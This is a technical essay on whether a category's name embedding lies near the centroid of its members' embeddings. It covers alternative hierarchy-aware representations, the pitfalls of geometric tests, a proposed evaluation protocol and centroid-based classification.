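Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that dogs are animals and not the other way round. Long before large language models, linguists looked for an asymmetric measure in the contexts where words appear. They started from the distributional inclusion hypothesis, that a word's typical contexts also occur with its hypernym. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) gives the example that most adjectives applicable to "poodle" also apply to "dog", but "straight-haired" applies only to "dog".

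This leads to a test of which of two words is more general. Suppose that "dog" has 80 typical contexts, "animal" has 200, and they share 72. The shared contexts make up 90 percent of those for "dog" but only 36 percent of those for "animal", which suggests that "animal" is the more general word.

Real text is less obliging. The linguist Laura Rimell pointed out in 2014 that "mane" is a likely context of "lion" but not of "animal", as Emerson reports. A writer who mentions a mane usually knows which animal has it, and has no reason to use the vaguer word. Pannitto et al., in *Refining the Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis*, give counts from a large collection of web pages:

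| Context | With the specific word | With "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| bark | 869 (dog) | 16 |
| gallop | 216 (horse) | 7 |

The inclusion hypothesis is about typical contexts, and barking is hardly typical of the word "animal". Barking and galloping would both meet a weaker requirement, under which a context need only occur once with the general word.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases weaken the distributional inclusion hypothesis. According to *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (2023), Geffet and Dagan found in 2005 that the hypothesis was largely valid in a real corpus. In *Inclusive yet Selective* (2014), Roller, Erk and Boleda found that it holds only for relevant dimensions of the word vectors. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as showing that the hypothesis fails for general-purpose vectors, and suggest that people may use "animal" in different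 contexts from the combined contexts of all the words for animals. If so, an embedding learned from the noun "animal" need not represent the category of animals.

Rimell's own proposal keeps the asymmetry between general and specific words but does not require the contexts of one to include those of the other. Removing the contexts of "lion" from those of "animal" leaves a coherent set, while removing the contexts of "animal" from those of "lion" leaves a less coherent one.

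A further difficulty is that real text mixes sentences about some members of a category with sentences about all of them. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* illustrates the hypothesis with a miniature corpus that contains "a dog barks", "a mammal barks" and "an animal barks". These sentences are true if some mammals and some animals bark, so the contexts of "dog" are also contexts of "animal". If people wrote only what is true of every member of a category, the contexts of "animal" would instead be contexts of "dog". All animals grow, so all dogs grow, but nobody would write that animals bark.

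Whether an average is a plausible hypernym depends partly on the kind of vectors being averaged. If words are represented by counts of their contexts, the average of "dog" and "cat" contains every context that occurs with either word, so it satisfies the simplest form of inclusion. Averaging word2vec vectors does not work this way, because it roughly corresponds to taking a geometric mean of the words' context probabilities.

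### Length as a sign of generality

In ordinary embeddings, vector length is the obvious place to look for an asymmetry between general concepts and their members. If the vector for a general concept's name were shorter than its members' vectors, as centroids and Park and colleagues' general concept vectors are, direction could encode what a word is about and length how general it is.

But other factors also affect the length of a word2vec vector. *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space* argues that a word's vector grows when the word appears repeatedly in similar contexts, and shrinks when different contexts pull it in different directions. It reports a length of 2.31 for "man" and 2.66 for "woman", and attributes the difference to "man" having a wider range of uses. A short vector may therefore belong to a general word, an ambiguous word or one with many uses.

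In 2023, Filip Klubička and John Kelleher studied when an embedding's length carries information about the hierarchy. They compared embeddings trained on ordinary text with embeddings trained on artificial text generated by random walks along the links of WordNet. Both kinds contained some information about which words are hypernyms of which. Only the embeddings trained on the WordNet walks carried it in their lengths, and Klubička and Kelleher traced this to the distribution of words in the training data. So length can encode generality, but it isn't safe to assume that it does in a model trained on ordinary text.

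### Encoding "is a kind of" as containment

Other researchers change the representation so that it explicitly encodes generality. Order embeddings change it least, since they still give each concept a single point. In the scheme that Emerson describes, all the numbers are zero or more, and one concept is a kind of another if its vector has a larger value in every dimension. If "dog" is at (3, 2) and "animal" is at (1, 1), then a dog is a kind of animal, but not the reverse. The point for "animal" is the lower-left corner of a region that extends upwards and to the right without limit, and everything in that region is an animal.

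This scheme rules out the claim about averages. If "dog" is at (3, 1.5) and "cat" is at (1.5, 3), their average is (2.25, 2.25). "Dog" is smaller than the average in the second dimension and "cat" is smaller in the first, so neither counts as a kind of it. A hypernym has to lie below every member in every dimension, which an average of different points never does. The fourth view is also too strong if taken literally, because order embeddings can represent generality with one point per concept by comparing coordinates instead of measuring closeness.

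Box embeddings represent each concept as a box, a region with limits on all sides. One concept is a kind of another if its box lies inside the other's. The size of a box can also represent a probability. If the box for "animal" has an area of 0.40 and the box for "dog" lies inside it with an area of 0.02, the probability that a dog is an animal is 1, and the probability that an animal is a dog is 0.02/0.40, or 5 percent. The average of any points in a box also lies in the box, though not necessarily at its centre. That average alone doesn't specify the box's boundary.

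Gaussian embeddings replace the sharp boundary with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean and a spread. General words should have wide distributions and specific words narrow ones. The usual way to compare two of them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution accounts for values drawn from the first. In one dimension, for distributions with the same mean and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

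ln(s₂/s₁) + s₁²/(2s₂²) − 1/2

The numbers from 1 to 9 have a standard deviation of 2.58, and the numbers from 4 to 6 have a standard deviation of 0.82. If a Gaussian represents each set, the divergence is 0.70 from the narrow set to the wide one and 3.35 from the wide set to the narrow one. The wide distribution covers everything in the narrow one, but the narrow distribution makes numbers such as 1 and 9 very unlikely. The Gaussians therefore distinguish two sets that have the same average, and the difference between the divergences shows which set is more general.

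A Gaussian fitted to a category's members has their centroid as its mean. On this account, the average is incomplete rather than wrong, because it gives the members' central location but not their spread. If the Gaussian is instead learned from a word's contexts, its mean has the same problems as any name embedding, and an ambiguous word such as "bass" could get a wide distribution without being general.

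Subspace embeddings, a more recent idea, represent a concept as a set of directions and all their combinations, which form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. More general concepts have more dimensions, and "dog" is a kind of "animal" if its subspace lies inside that of "animal". Containment can be measured by projecting unit vectors from one subspace onto the other and averaging their squared lengths. If "dog" has two dimensions and lies within the ten dimensions of "animal", this average is 1 from "dog" to "animal" and 2/10, or 0.2, in the other direction. Kommers and colleagues suggested a similar idea earlier, that a general concept acts like a hyperplane on which its members lie. Any subspace that contains the members also contains their centroid, but this doesn't show that the centroid has a special role, because the subspace also contains every other combination of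 the members' vectors, including the difference between "dog" and "cat".

### Hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic embeddings again represent each concept as a single point, but in hyperbolic space instead of flat space. A tree that splits in two at every level has about a thousand branches after ten levels and a million after twenty. In a flat plane, a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius r, so the branches soon get crowded. In a hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially. At a radius of 10, it is about 69,000, compared with 63 in a flat plane.

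The Poincaré ball represents this space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2|x − y|² / ((1 − |x|²)(1 − |y|²)))

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the edge of the ball the denominator is close to zero, so points that look close together on the page can be far apart. Poincaré embeddings usually place general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The distance itself is still symmetric. The asymmetry comes from comparing how far two concepts are from the centre.

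Suppose two specific concepts each lie 0.9 of the way from the centre to the edge, in directions at right angles. Each is a hyperbolic distance of 2.94 from the centre, and they are 5.20 apart. The route through the centre is 5.89, so the direct route is 88 percent as long. In flat space it would be 71 percent. Hyperbolic space thus behaves more like a tree than flat space does, since every path between branches of a tree passes through a common ancestor.

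In hyperbolic space, the midpoint of the shortest path between the two concepts is only 0.87 from the centre, or 30 percent of the concepts' own distance. In flat space it would be 71 percent. Averaging in hyperbolic space therefore gives points much closer to the centre, where general concepts lie. Of all these alternatives, hyperbolic space is the most compatible with the idea that a general concept is an average of specific ones, as long as the average follows the geometry of the space.

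In 2024 Yuan He and colleagues applied this geometry to sentence encoders in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*. They treated the output of existing encoders as points in a Poincaré ball and retrained the encoders with two objectives. The first pulls a concept towards its parent and away from unrelated concepts, and the second pulls the parent closer to the centre than the child. The method predicts whether a dog is a kind of animal from both the distance between their embeddings and which embedding is nearer the centre. The retrained encoders were better than the originals at inferring indirect links in a hierarchy and predicting missing ones.

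### The reply from ordinary embeddings

These successes don't show that ordinary embeddings lack a hierarchy. Developers usually train order and Poincaré embeddings on pairs from WordNet or a similar database, and He and colleagues also retrained their encoders on hierarchies. An embedding trained to put "animal" closer to the centre than "dog" will tend to do so. Its success shows that the space can represent a hierarchy and that the training worked, but not how much of that hierarchy the original encoder already contained in some other form.

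He and colleagues' results are a hint that the text encoder already contained a good deal of useful information before retraining. Their retrained encoders also carried over what they had learned from one hierarchy to another. A model that had only memorised the positions of its training concepts couldn't do this, so the encoders must have used information about word meanings that was already in the text encoder. The result doesn't show that this information originally took the form of averages, directions or regions.

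Gaussian embeddings can learn from plain text instead of a database, and *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* aims to detect hypernyms without labelled pairs by preserving the inclusion of contexts. Gupta and colleagues cite it as a positive result for vectors optimised to preserve inclusion. These methods are better evidence for the fourth view than those trained on WordNet, because they suggest that text contains an asymmetry between general and specific words that ordinary training may not preserve in an easily readable form.

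In Nava and Wyart's tree model, each word is an ordinary point, and the cosine between any two words gives their distance in the tree, with no need for regions or curved space. But "bird" has a cosine of 0.29 both with "animal" above it and with a word such as "sparrow" below it, and all the vectors have the same length. Comparing two vectors on their own therefore cannot show which word is more general. That information exists only in the wider arrangement, for instance in how many close neighbours each word has, which Kommers and colleagues counted.

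## What a fair geometric test must rule out

The four views disagree partly about what a high cosine or a good rank means. If "berry" is near the average of the berries, the model may have learned that strawberries are berries, but the result can also come from how a researcher chose the words, built the average or measured closeness.

### Members help to make their own average

Each member's vector is part of the centroid and pulls the centroid towards itself. In the earlier notation, a name has a cosine of a/|c| with the centroid, while a typical member included in the average has a cosine of |c|. The name therefore comes out ahead only if a is greater than |c|², which requires a to exceed s and

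n > (1 − s)/(a − s)

When s is 0.4 and a is 0.5, the name is closer to the centroid than the members are only if the average includes more than six members. In an average of three, the members have a cosine of 0.77 with the centroid and the name has 0.65. In an average of ten, the members have 0.68 and the name has 0.74, even though the word embeddings haven't changed.

A fair test compares the name with members left out of the average. A left-out member's cosine with the average is s/|c|, which is 0.52 when the average contains three members and 0.59 when it contains ten. The name's cosine is higher in both cases because a is greater than s.

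In *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona*, each word counts toward its own category's centroid, which makes the test too easy to pass in small categories. The study counted a word as correctly placed if its cosine with that centroid was at least one standard deviation above its average cosine with all 27 centroids, and 124 of 125 placements passed. But the category "medicine" contains only one word, which has a cosine of 1 with its own centroid whatever its vector is. In a category of two, even words at right angles to each other have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. Five unrelated words in the study's 24 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.45 with their own centroid and about 0 with the others, so most of them would pass. The study's clustering test is better evidence because it has a random baseline. The two Toki Pona models scored 0.26 and 0.27 on a standard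 measure of how compact and separate clusters are, compared with 0.17 for random vectors.

### A direction that all embeddings share

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 sentence encoders. This average, μ, would be close to zero if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, but its length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. For embeddings of length one, the average cosine between two random sentences is |μ|², so it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.74.

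Averaging raises these cosines further. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, |μ| is 0.85 and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.72. The average of ten random sentences has a cosine of 0.83 with any other random sentence, by the centroid formula. A category name with a cosine of 0.83 to the centroid of ten members might therefore be unrelated to them. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, where |μ| is 0.19, the same cosine is only 0.10.

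If every embedding contained the same μ, at right angles to the rest of the vector, μ would add the same amount to every dot product and leave the ranking of words unchanged. Tests based on ranks are therefore less affected by this problem than raw cosines, but they are still affected, because real words differ in how much of the shared direction they contain.

A researcher can subtract μ from every embedding, or remove each embedding's projection onto μ, and then rescale. Ren and colleagues prefer to remove the projection, because errors in the estimated length of μ then have no effect. Removing the projection clearly improved classification in 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly harmed it in none. Stronger corrections were not reliably better. In tests on five encoders, subtracting μ and then removing the two strongest remaining directions worked slightly better for the two with the longest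 μ, but full whitening lowered each encoder's average benchmark score, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) nevertheless recommends whitening for bias tests, which compare how close words are to two contrasting sets of other words. The two recommendations are compatible, because a correction may make measurements more reliable while removing information that other tasks need. But whitening creates right angles by itself, so using it in a test of categories also brings in the dispute over those angles.

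The choice of texts used to estimate μ matters too. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, the median cosine between two papers was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean, removed the strongest remaining direction and standardised each dimension. Some of the original similarity was presumably real, because all the papers were about transport. Likewise, subtracting the average of a list of animals may remove what "animal" has in common with them. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) reports that word vectors cluster by frequency, so an average that counts every word once differs from one that weights words by frequency. A broad sample of nouns is a sensible choice for a test of categories.

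Subtracting the mean does not help if a few dimensions contain much of the remaining variation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. On ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative improved on cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation with the correct answers. On the other nine, the improvement was 0.055, and the best measures were ones that a few large entries can't dominate. Parupudi considers cosine suspect if a single dimension holds more than 1 percent of the total variance. Most encoders that developers had trained for similarity tasks did not exceed this threshold.

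### Hubs, frequent words and short vectors

Some words are near neighbours of a very large number of others. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) defines a hub as an item that is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, ten times the expected number. In many high-dimensional spaces, the distances between points are nearly equal, so a point slightly closer than usual to the middle of the data becomes a neighbour of many others. Centroid tests are especially vulnerable to this because averaging also moves the centroid towards the middle.

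Nielsen and colleagues found that hubs among the unembedding vectors of five language models were mostly junk, including long runs of spaces and fragments such as "glimp" and "careg", and were not the most frequent tokens. Hubs among the models' predictions were frequent tokens such as "the" and "and", which are often reasonable guesses. Matching words for frequency therefore doesn't remove every hub.

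Sentence encoders have the same problem, and its severity depends on how they combine the vectors of individual tokens. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test in which 6,980 queries each retrieved ten of 100,000 passages. When the encoder used the vector of the special token that represents the whole text, 97.45 percent of the passages were never retrieved. At least 30 percent would have been left out in any case, because 6,980 queries can retrieve at most 69,800 different passages. The rest were left out because the queries kept retrieving the same few passages.

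Frequency alone can create hubs. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, trained word2vec-style embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on copies with the tokens shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its contexts. Quigley then linked each of 2,000 sampled words to its 15 nearest neighbours. The best-connected word had 74 links after training on the original text, but about 900 after training on shuffled text.

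Word frequency can also bias measurements in either direction. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), earlier research found that frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a study of contextual embeddings in which frequent words had longer vectors and cosine underestimated their similarity. No single correction would suit both cases, so it is safer to compare a category's name with other words of similar frequency.

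Vector length matters most for Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. The squared distance from a word v to the centroid c is

|v − c|² = |v|² + |c|² − 2(v · c)

so a short vector can be close to the centroid merely by being short. In the ten-member example, the name has length one and lies 0.68 from the centroid. An irrelevant word with a length of 0.3 and a cosine of only 0.3 with the centroid lies 0.65 from it, and so comes out ahead. In the word2vec vectors that Google released, Quigley found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the orderings of word pairs by Euclidean distance and by cosine. For a set of GloVe vectors it was 0.77. If all the candidate words have length one, the two measures rank them identically.

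A further check on hubs is to take one name and rank the centroids of many categories by their closeness to it, rather than ranking many names by their closeness to one centroid. If a name is close to everything, that general closeness doesn't raise the rank of its own category.

### Misleading names and members

An ambiguous name can lie far from its members even if one of its senses fits them well. Suppose a name's vector is an equal mixture of two senses at right angles to each other, and only one relates to the category. The name's cosine with the centroid is then 0.71 times that sense's own cosine, so 0.74 becomes 0.52. Nava and Wyart avoided this by keeping only nouns that matched exactly one of their candidate WordNet concepts, but this may exclude many everyday words, which tend to have several senses.

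*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) uses a sentence encoder to embed dictionary definitions instead of bare words, so each sense of a word gets its own embedding. Using definitions could distort a centroid test, though. If the dictionary defines strawberries, apples and pears as kinds of fruit, the average of their embeddings may be close to the embedding of "fruit" simply because all three definitions contain the word.

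Spelling can have a similar effect. "Strawberry", "blackberry" and "raspberry" all contain "berry". Word2vec treats each word as an unrelated symbol, but a sentence encoder may split them so that all three end in the same piece. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that the nearest neighbours of the token "Z" in one version of GPT-2 included "ze", "zag" and "zig", which share only a letter with it. The standard example of the claim about averages is therefore a poor test of a modern encoder.

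WordNet's lists of members are also a problem because they include words that a model may have learned little about. Kommers and colleagues noticed mithraism and shamanism under "religion", and thanatology and cryptanalysis under "science". Lee, Weber and colleagues suggest that tokens absent from the training text probably keep their initial random vectors.

A few meaningless member vectors lower the name's cosine with the centroid only moderately. If three of the ten members in the running example have random vectors, the cosine falls from 0.74 to 0.68. If those three vectors are also twice as long as the others and nobody rescales them, it falls to 0.58.

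Words whose vectors lie close together do not always form a category. Quigley ran a clustering algorithm on the released word2vec and GloVe vectors, and many of the densest clusters seemed to come from document formats, such as lists of athletes and the city names that open news reports. Colours, animals and body parts did not form clusters. A test is safer if it uses category members that people name when asked for examples, and if it is repeated with different random samples of them.

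### Fitted vectors and words that are not really new

A fitted concept vector must be tested on words that were not used to fit it. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge from two words' vectors whether one was a hypernym of the other. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the general word was new, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. The network had apparently learned about particular words instead of a general relation.

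The study of dictionary definitions guards against this by never letting a sense from a training pair appear in a test pair. A fair test should also keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split. Park and colleagues' word lists included plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split could put "dog" in the fitting set and "Dogs" in the held-out set. The split samples they used for their right angles reduce the overlap between a parent's words and its child's, but don't keep forms of the same word together.

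### The wording around the word

Developers train most sentence encoders on sentences, and some encoders handle single words badly. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gave seven encoders the same words with different wordings around them. The table shows how well the resulting cosines correlated with people's similarity ratings for 999 word pairs.

| Encoder | dog | meaning: dog | Represent the semantic concept: dog |
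|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

If voyage-3 failed a centroid test with bare words, the failure would be weak evidence of how it represents categories, because no wording was best for all the encoders. Even adding a space before the word changed some results. It raised the score for Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 0.29 to 0.50 and lowered the score for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large from 0.57 to 0.49.

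*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six encoders on 11 standard tasks with about 40 instructions per task. Changing the instruction usually changed scores by a few percent, but by as much as 30 to 45 percent for some combinations of encoder and task. Any of the six encoders could rank first if it got its best instructions and the others got their worst. Someone who tries many wordings and reports only the best could similarly make a theory about categories look well supported.

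Adding the same words to every input also changes the shared direction. When Ren and colleagues put a classification instruction before each sentence, μ turned by about 30 degrees and its length rose from 0.85 to 0.93, so the average cosine between random sentences rose from 0.72 to 0.86. A researcher therefore has to estimate μ again for each wording.

### What each test can show

Even with all these precautions, different tests answer different questions.

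| Test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The name is among the M words nearest to the centroid | The name is closely related to the members | Whether it is related as a category or only by topic |
| The name beats left-out members | The name is more central than a typical member | Whether its frequency explains this |
| The name beats broader and neighbouring categories | The closeness is specific to this category | Whether the name lies at the centroid |
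| Members beat random non-members | Members are related to the name | Nearly everything about hierarchy |
| Left-out members score highly on a fitted vector | New members share a direction with the old ones | Where the name lies |
| Results disappear after shuffling | The true grouping matters | Whether the grouping reflects hierarchy or topic |
| The Euclidean distance to the centroid is close to zero | The name lies at the average | Nothing, if the distance is small compared with the members' spread |

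A test that compares a concept's members with random words is easy to pass. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares a concept's similarity to a member with its average similarity to four random non-members. That suits the study's purpose of comparing models with and without training on images. But "kennel", which is related to dogs but isn't a category of them, would probably also be closer to "dog" than to four random nouns.

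The names of neighbouring and broader categories are harder comparisons. Nava and Wyart's tree model predicts a cosine of 0.69 between the average of ten birds and "bird", 0.20 for "animal", 0.06 for "mammal", and 0.20 for a bird left out of the average. A test that includes all these comparisons can show whether a name is close to the average because of its place in the hierarchy or because it belongs to the same broad subject.

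A shuffled baseline rules out different explanations depending on what the researcher shuffles. Exchanging category names tests whether a name belongs with its own members, but leaves hubs and the shared direction in place. Building false categories from real words shows how compact a group of the same size looks by chance. Retraining on shuffled text, as Quigley did, shows what word frequency can produce without meaningful contexts, but this is possible only if the researcher can train the model.

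Quigley also compared embeddings with random clouds of points that had the same covariance, and the results bear on the case for hyperbolic space. A standard measure of how tree-like a set of distances is gave nearly the same values for rescaled word vectors as for random clouds. Without rescaling, the GloVe vectors looked more tree-like than the random clouds, but Quigley's own models showed the same effect when trained on shuffled text. By one estimate, the small neighbourhoods around words had 26 or 27 dimensions, compared with 61 to 71 in the random clouds, and shuffling the training text removed most of this difference. So word co-occurrence does create local structure, but the measure of tree-likeness gives little evidence that this structure is a tree.

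A cosine test cannot prove that information is missing. Nastase and Merlo found nearly perpendicular embeddings that performed alike. In a version of RoBERTa, they also found two embeddings of the same sentence that were close together but performed very differently on linguistic tests. A name far from its centroid is therefore evidence against the claim about averages, but not evidence that the model lacks information about the category.

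### Rereading the 2015 scores

Kommers and colleagues ranked the words in the lexicon by their cosine with the sum of the members, but do not say whether they first removed the summed words. If they left them in, the scores understate how close the names were. A name would have had to rank above every summed member to be correct on the first guess, and summing ten members instead of three would have helped partly by reducing each member's share of the sum. Two of the wrong answers they mention, "Merced" for Californian cities and "southeastern" for compass points, look like words from outside the sums, which suggests but doesn't prove that they removed the summed words.

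Frequent names are a larger concern, because there was no shuffled baseline and some categories appeared many times. The McRae norms supplied 98 animals, enough for 32 of the 167 trials with three members and nine of the 34 trials with ten. DVRS succeeded with one guess in eight of the ten-member trials. All eight could have been animal trials, so one frequent, well-placed name might explain the whole score.

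The trials that summed all of a category's members are safer evidence because each category counts once. The category's name ranked first for nine of 39 categories with DVRS and for three with word2vec. Allowing for chance, the true rates could plausibly be 13 to 38 percent for DVRS and 3 to 20 percent for word2vec.

Ambiguous names and WordNet's obscure members probably lowered the scores. So did the McRae labels, since a sum could produce a reasonable category that nobody had listed. But the researchers chose the WordNet categories themselves and picked the third collection because they expected it to work, which probably raised the scores. With biases in both directions, the scores are neither a lower nor an upper limit on the true rate. The shared direction affects these ranks less than it affects the researchers' count of neighbours, which used a fixed cosine cut-off.

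The scores support the conclusion that the sum of a category's members is often close to the category's name, and closer in DVRS than in word2vec. They can't show that hierarchy explains the closeness, because Kommers and colleagues never checked whether the sum of the fruits was closer to "fruit" than to "food" or "vegetable".

### A protocol for a sentence encoder

A current sentence encoder is cheap to run, so one study could address all of these problems:

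1. Choose at least two encoders with different shared means, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and multilingual-e5-large-instruct. Check how much variance the largest dimension holds.
2. Before computing any embeddings, choose about 100 categories with at least 20 familiar members each. Each name should have one dominant sense, and no member should contain the name, which rules out "strawberry" as a test of "berry". Record the broader category and the neighbouring categories for each.
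3. Fix five wordings in advance, including the bare word and a short sentence, and use them identically for names and members.
4. For each encoder and wording, estimate μ from several thousand other nouns. Remove each embedding's projection onto μ and rescale to length one. Report the results with and without this step.
5. Average ten randomly chosen members. Rank the name against the left-out members, the broader and neighbouring categories, and a few hundred nouns of similar frequency, but not against the ten averaged members. Repeat this with 100 random samples.
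6. Reverse the test by ranking all the centroids by their closeness to each name.
7. Exchange names at random between categories whose names are about equally frequent, and repeat the measurements 1,000 times. Do the same with false categories built from members of similar frequency.
8. Fit a concept vector to half of the members and project the other half and the name onto it, keeping all forms of a word in the same half.
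9. Count each category once when calculating uncertainty. With 100 categories, a success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The study should also report a and s for each category, since the limit a/√s shows whether averaging more members would help. It should state which vector each result concerns. For example, Shani and colleagues tested typicality against the embedding of a category's name, but their appendix captions describe the measure as similarity to a centroid.

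| View | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The name lies near the average | The name beats left-out members and broader categories in most cases, under every wording, and a/√s is close to 1 |
| The concept is a shared direction | Left-out members have nearly equal projections onto the fitted vector, well above those of other words, while the name ranks no higher than an ordinary member |
| The geometry follows co-occurrence | Names are closer to the members they appear with more often, even among pairs equally far apart in WordNet |
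| One point is not enough | Closeness to the centroid can't separate a category from a broader one, but a measure that includes the members' spread can, even for new categories |

Some of these results could occur together. For instance, co-occurrence could still be the cause if members shared a direction and the name had no special place. Park and colleagues' theory concerns the unembedding vectors of language models, so a negative result from a sentence encoder would limit how far the theory extends without refuting it. The first row is the easiest to prove wrong. If s is greater than a in most categories after all these precautions, the names are less central than ordinary members, and the claim about averages fails for that encoder.

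## Whether centroids serve for classification and for learning new categories

People who sort documents or photographs need a rule that recognises new animals, and seldom need to know where the word "animal" lies. The average embedding of some known animals can serve as the basis for such a rule even if the word's embedding is far away. This use of centroids has been studied separately and can fail in different ways.

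### How a centroid classifies

A nearest-centroid classifier averages the embeddings of the labelled examples in each category, then gives a new item the category whose centroid is closest. Han and Karypis described the method for documents in 2000. With ordinary distance, an item x belongs to category 1 rather than category 2 if

2x · (c₁ − c₂) > |c₁|² − |c₂|²

because the term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels. The boundary between the two categories is therefore flat. It lies halfway between the centroids, at right angles to the line that joins them.

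Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, adapt the encoder to this rule. During training, the program repeatedly picks a few categories, averages a few examples of each, and calculates the probability that another example x belongs to category k:

p(k | x) = exp(−|x − cₖ|²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − cⱼ|²)

It then adjusts the network so that the correct category becomes more probable. After training, a new category needs only a handful of examples and no change to the network. This shows that training can produce a space in which averages work well, much as the retrained hyperbolic encoders showed for hierarchies, but not that an ordinary encoder already has such a space.

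Classifying by centroid does not use the vector for the category's name. Suppose the vectors for two birds typically have a cosine of 0.4, as do those for two fish, while those for a bird and a fish have a cosine of 0.1. A new bird then has a cosine of 0.59 with the average of ten birds and 0.15 with the average of ten fish. The classifier will usually label the new bird correctly, even if the vector for the word "bird" is at right angles to every bird's vector. In the word2vec vectors that Gupta and colleagues studied, an individual left out of the average would have a cosine of about 0.40 with its category's centroid, compared with 0.16 with the vector for the category's name.

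Some categories don't have a meaningful name. Mohanna and Ait Bachir (2025), in *A Centroid Based Framework for Text Classification in ITSM Environments*, point out that companies often file requests for technical support under codes such as "INCTYPE_47". The average of the requests' embeddings can be useful for sorting requests, even though there is no reason to expect the embedding of the code to lie near it. Accurate classification by centroids is therefore not evidence that the embedding of a category's name lies near the average of its members.

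### Averaging up a tree

Methods differ in how they compute the centroid of a parent category in a hierarchy. Ferrandin and colleagues (2015) count every example towards its own category and all the categories above it, so a child with more examples has more influence on the parent's centroid. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) averages the children's centroids with equal weight. Mohanna and Ait Bachir use only the examples labelled with the parent category itself, or the children's examples if there are none.

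The choice can matter a lot. For example, "animal" might have 90 examples of dogs, centred on (1, 0), and ten of fish, centred on (0, 1).

| Weighting | Centroid of "animal" | Cosine with a typical dog | Cosine with a typical fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example equally | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Every child equally | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Every child equally, with dogs divided into hounds and terriers | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.89 | 0.45 |

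If nine out of ten future items are dogs, the first centroid is closer to them on average. But a classifier using it would probably miss the fish, which are no farther from the second centroid than the dogs are. The third row shows that equal weighting also has a problem, because the result changes when someone divides a branch differently, even though the animals are the same. The word "animal" also has no single "average of the animals" to lie near. Arora and colleagues' account of merged words would favour yet another choice, weights based on how often each word occurs in text.

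Comparing an item with parent and child categories at the same time, as Ferrandin and colleagues' system does, creates another difficulty, because averages of many examples tend to have higher cosines with everything than averages of a few. Suppose items in the same lowest-level category have a cosine of 0.5, items in sibling categories have a cosine of 0.3, and a parent has five such categories with ten examples each. A new item then has a cosine of 0.67 with its own category's centroid and 0.57 with the parent's. If its own category had only one example, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.51, and the classifier would tend to stop at the parent. Stopping there may be sensibly cautious, but it results from the number of examples rather than the item's meaning.

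### Support tickets and students' answers

Mohanna and Ait Bachir tested centroids on 8,968 support tickets in 123 categories. They gave each category two centroids, one from a sentence encoder and one from weighted word counts. For each new ticket, they ranked the categories once with each type of centroid, then combined the two ranks r₁ and r₂ into the score 1/(40 + r₁) + 1/(40 + r₂).

They compared this with a support vector machine, which learns boundaries that separate the categories by the widest possible margin, and with a method that uses only the three most similar past tickets. Both used the same two kinds of features. The hierarchical F1 score in the table gives partial credit for a prediction in the right branch.

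| Method | Hierarchical F1 | Correct category in the top three | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 0.731 | 0.681 | 0.471 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.497 |
| Three nearest tickets | 0.611 | 0.523 | 0.359 |
| Always the most common category | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The centroids' lead in the first column is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.007). The support vector machine was somewhat better at finding the exact category. The main advantage of centroids was that they were faster to update. Adding one ticket took 0.06 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds to retrain the support vector machine. Centroids took longer to classify each ticket (2.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.05), but few help desks would notice the difference.

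These results provide little evidence about parent centroids. More than 90 percent of the tickets were at the same depth, and the setting that worked best on the validation data scored only the most specific category in each path, without its parents. The scores also combine sentence embeddings with word counts, so they don't show how well the embeddings would do alone.

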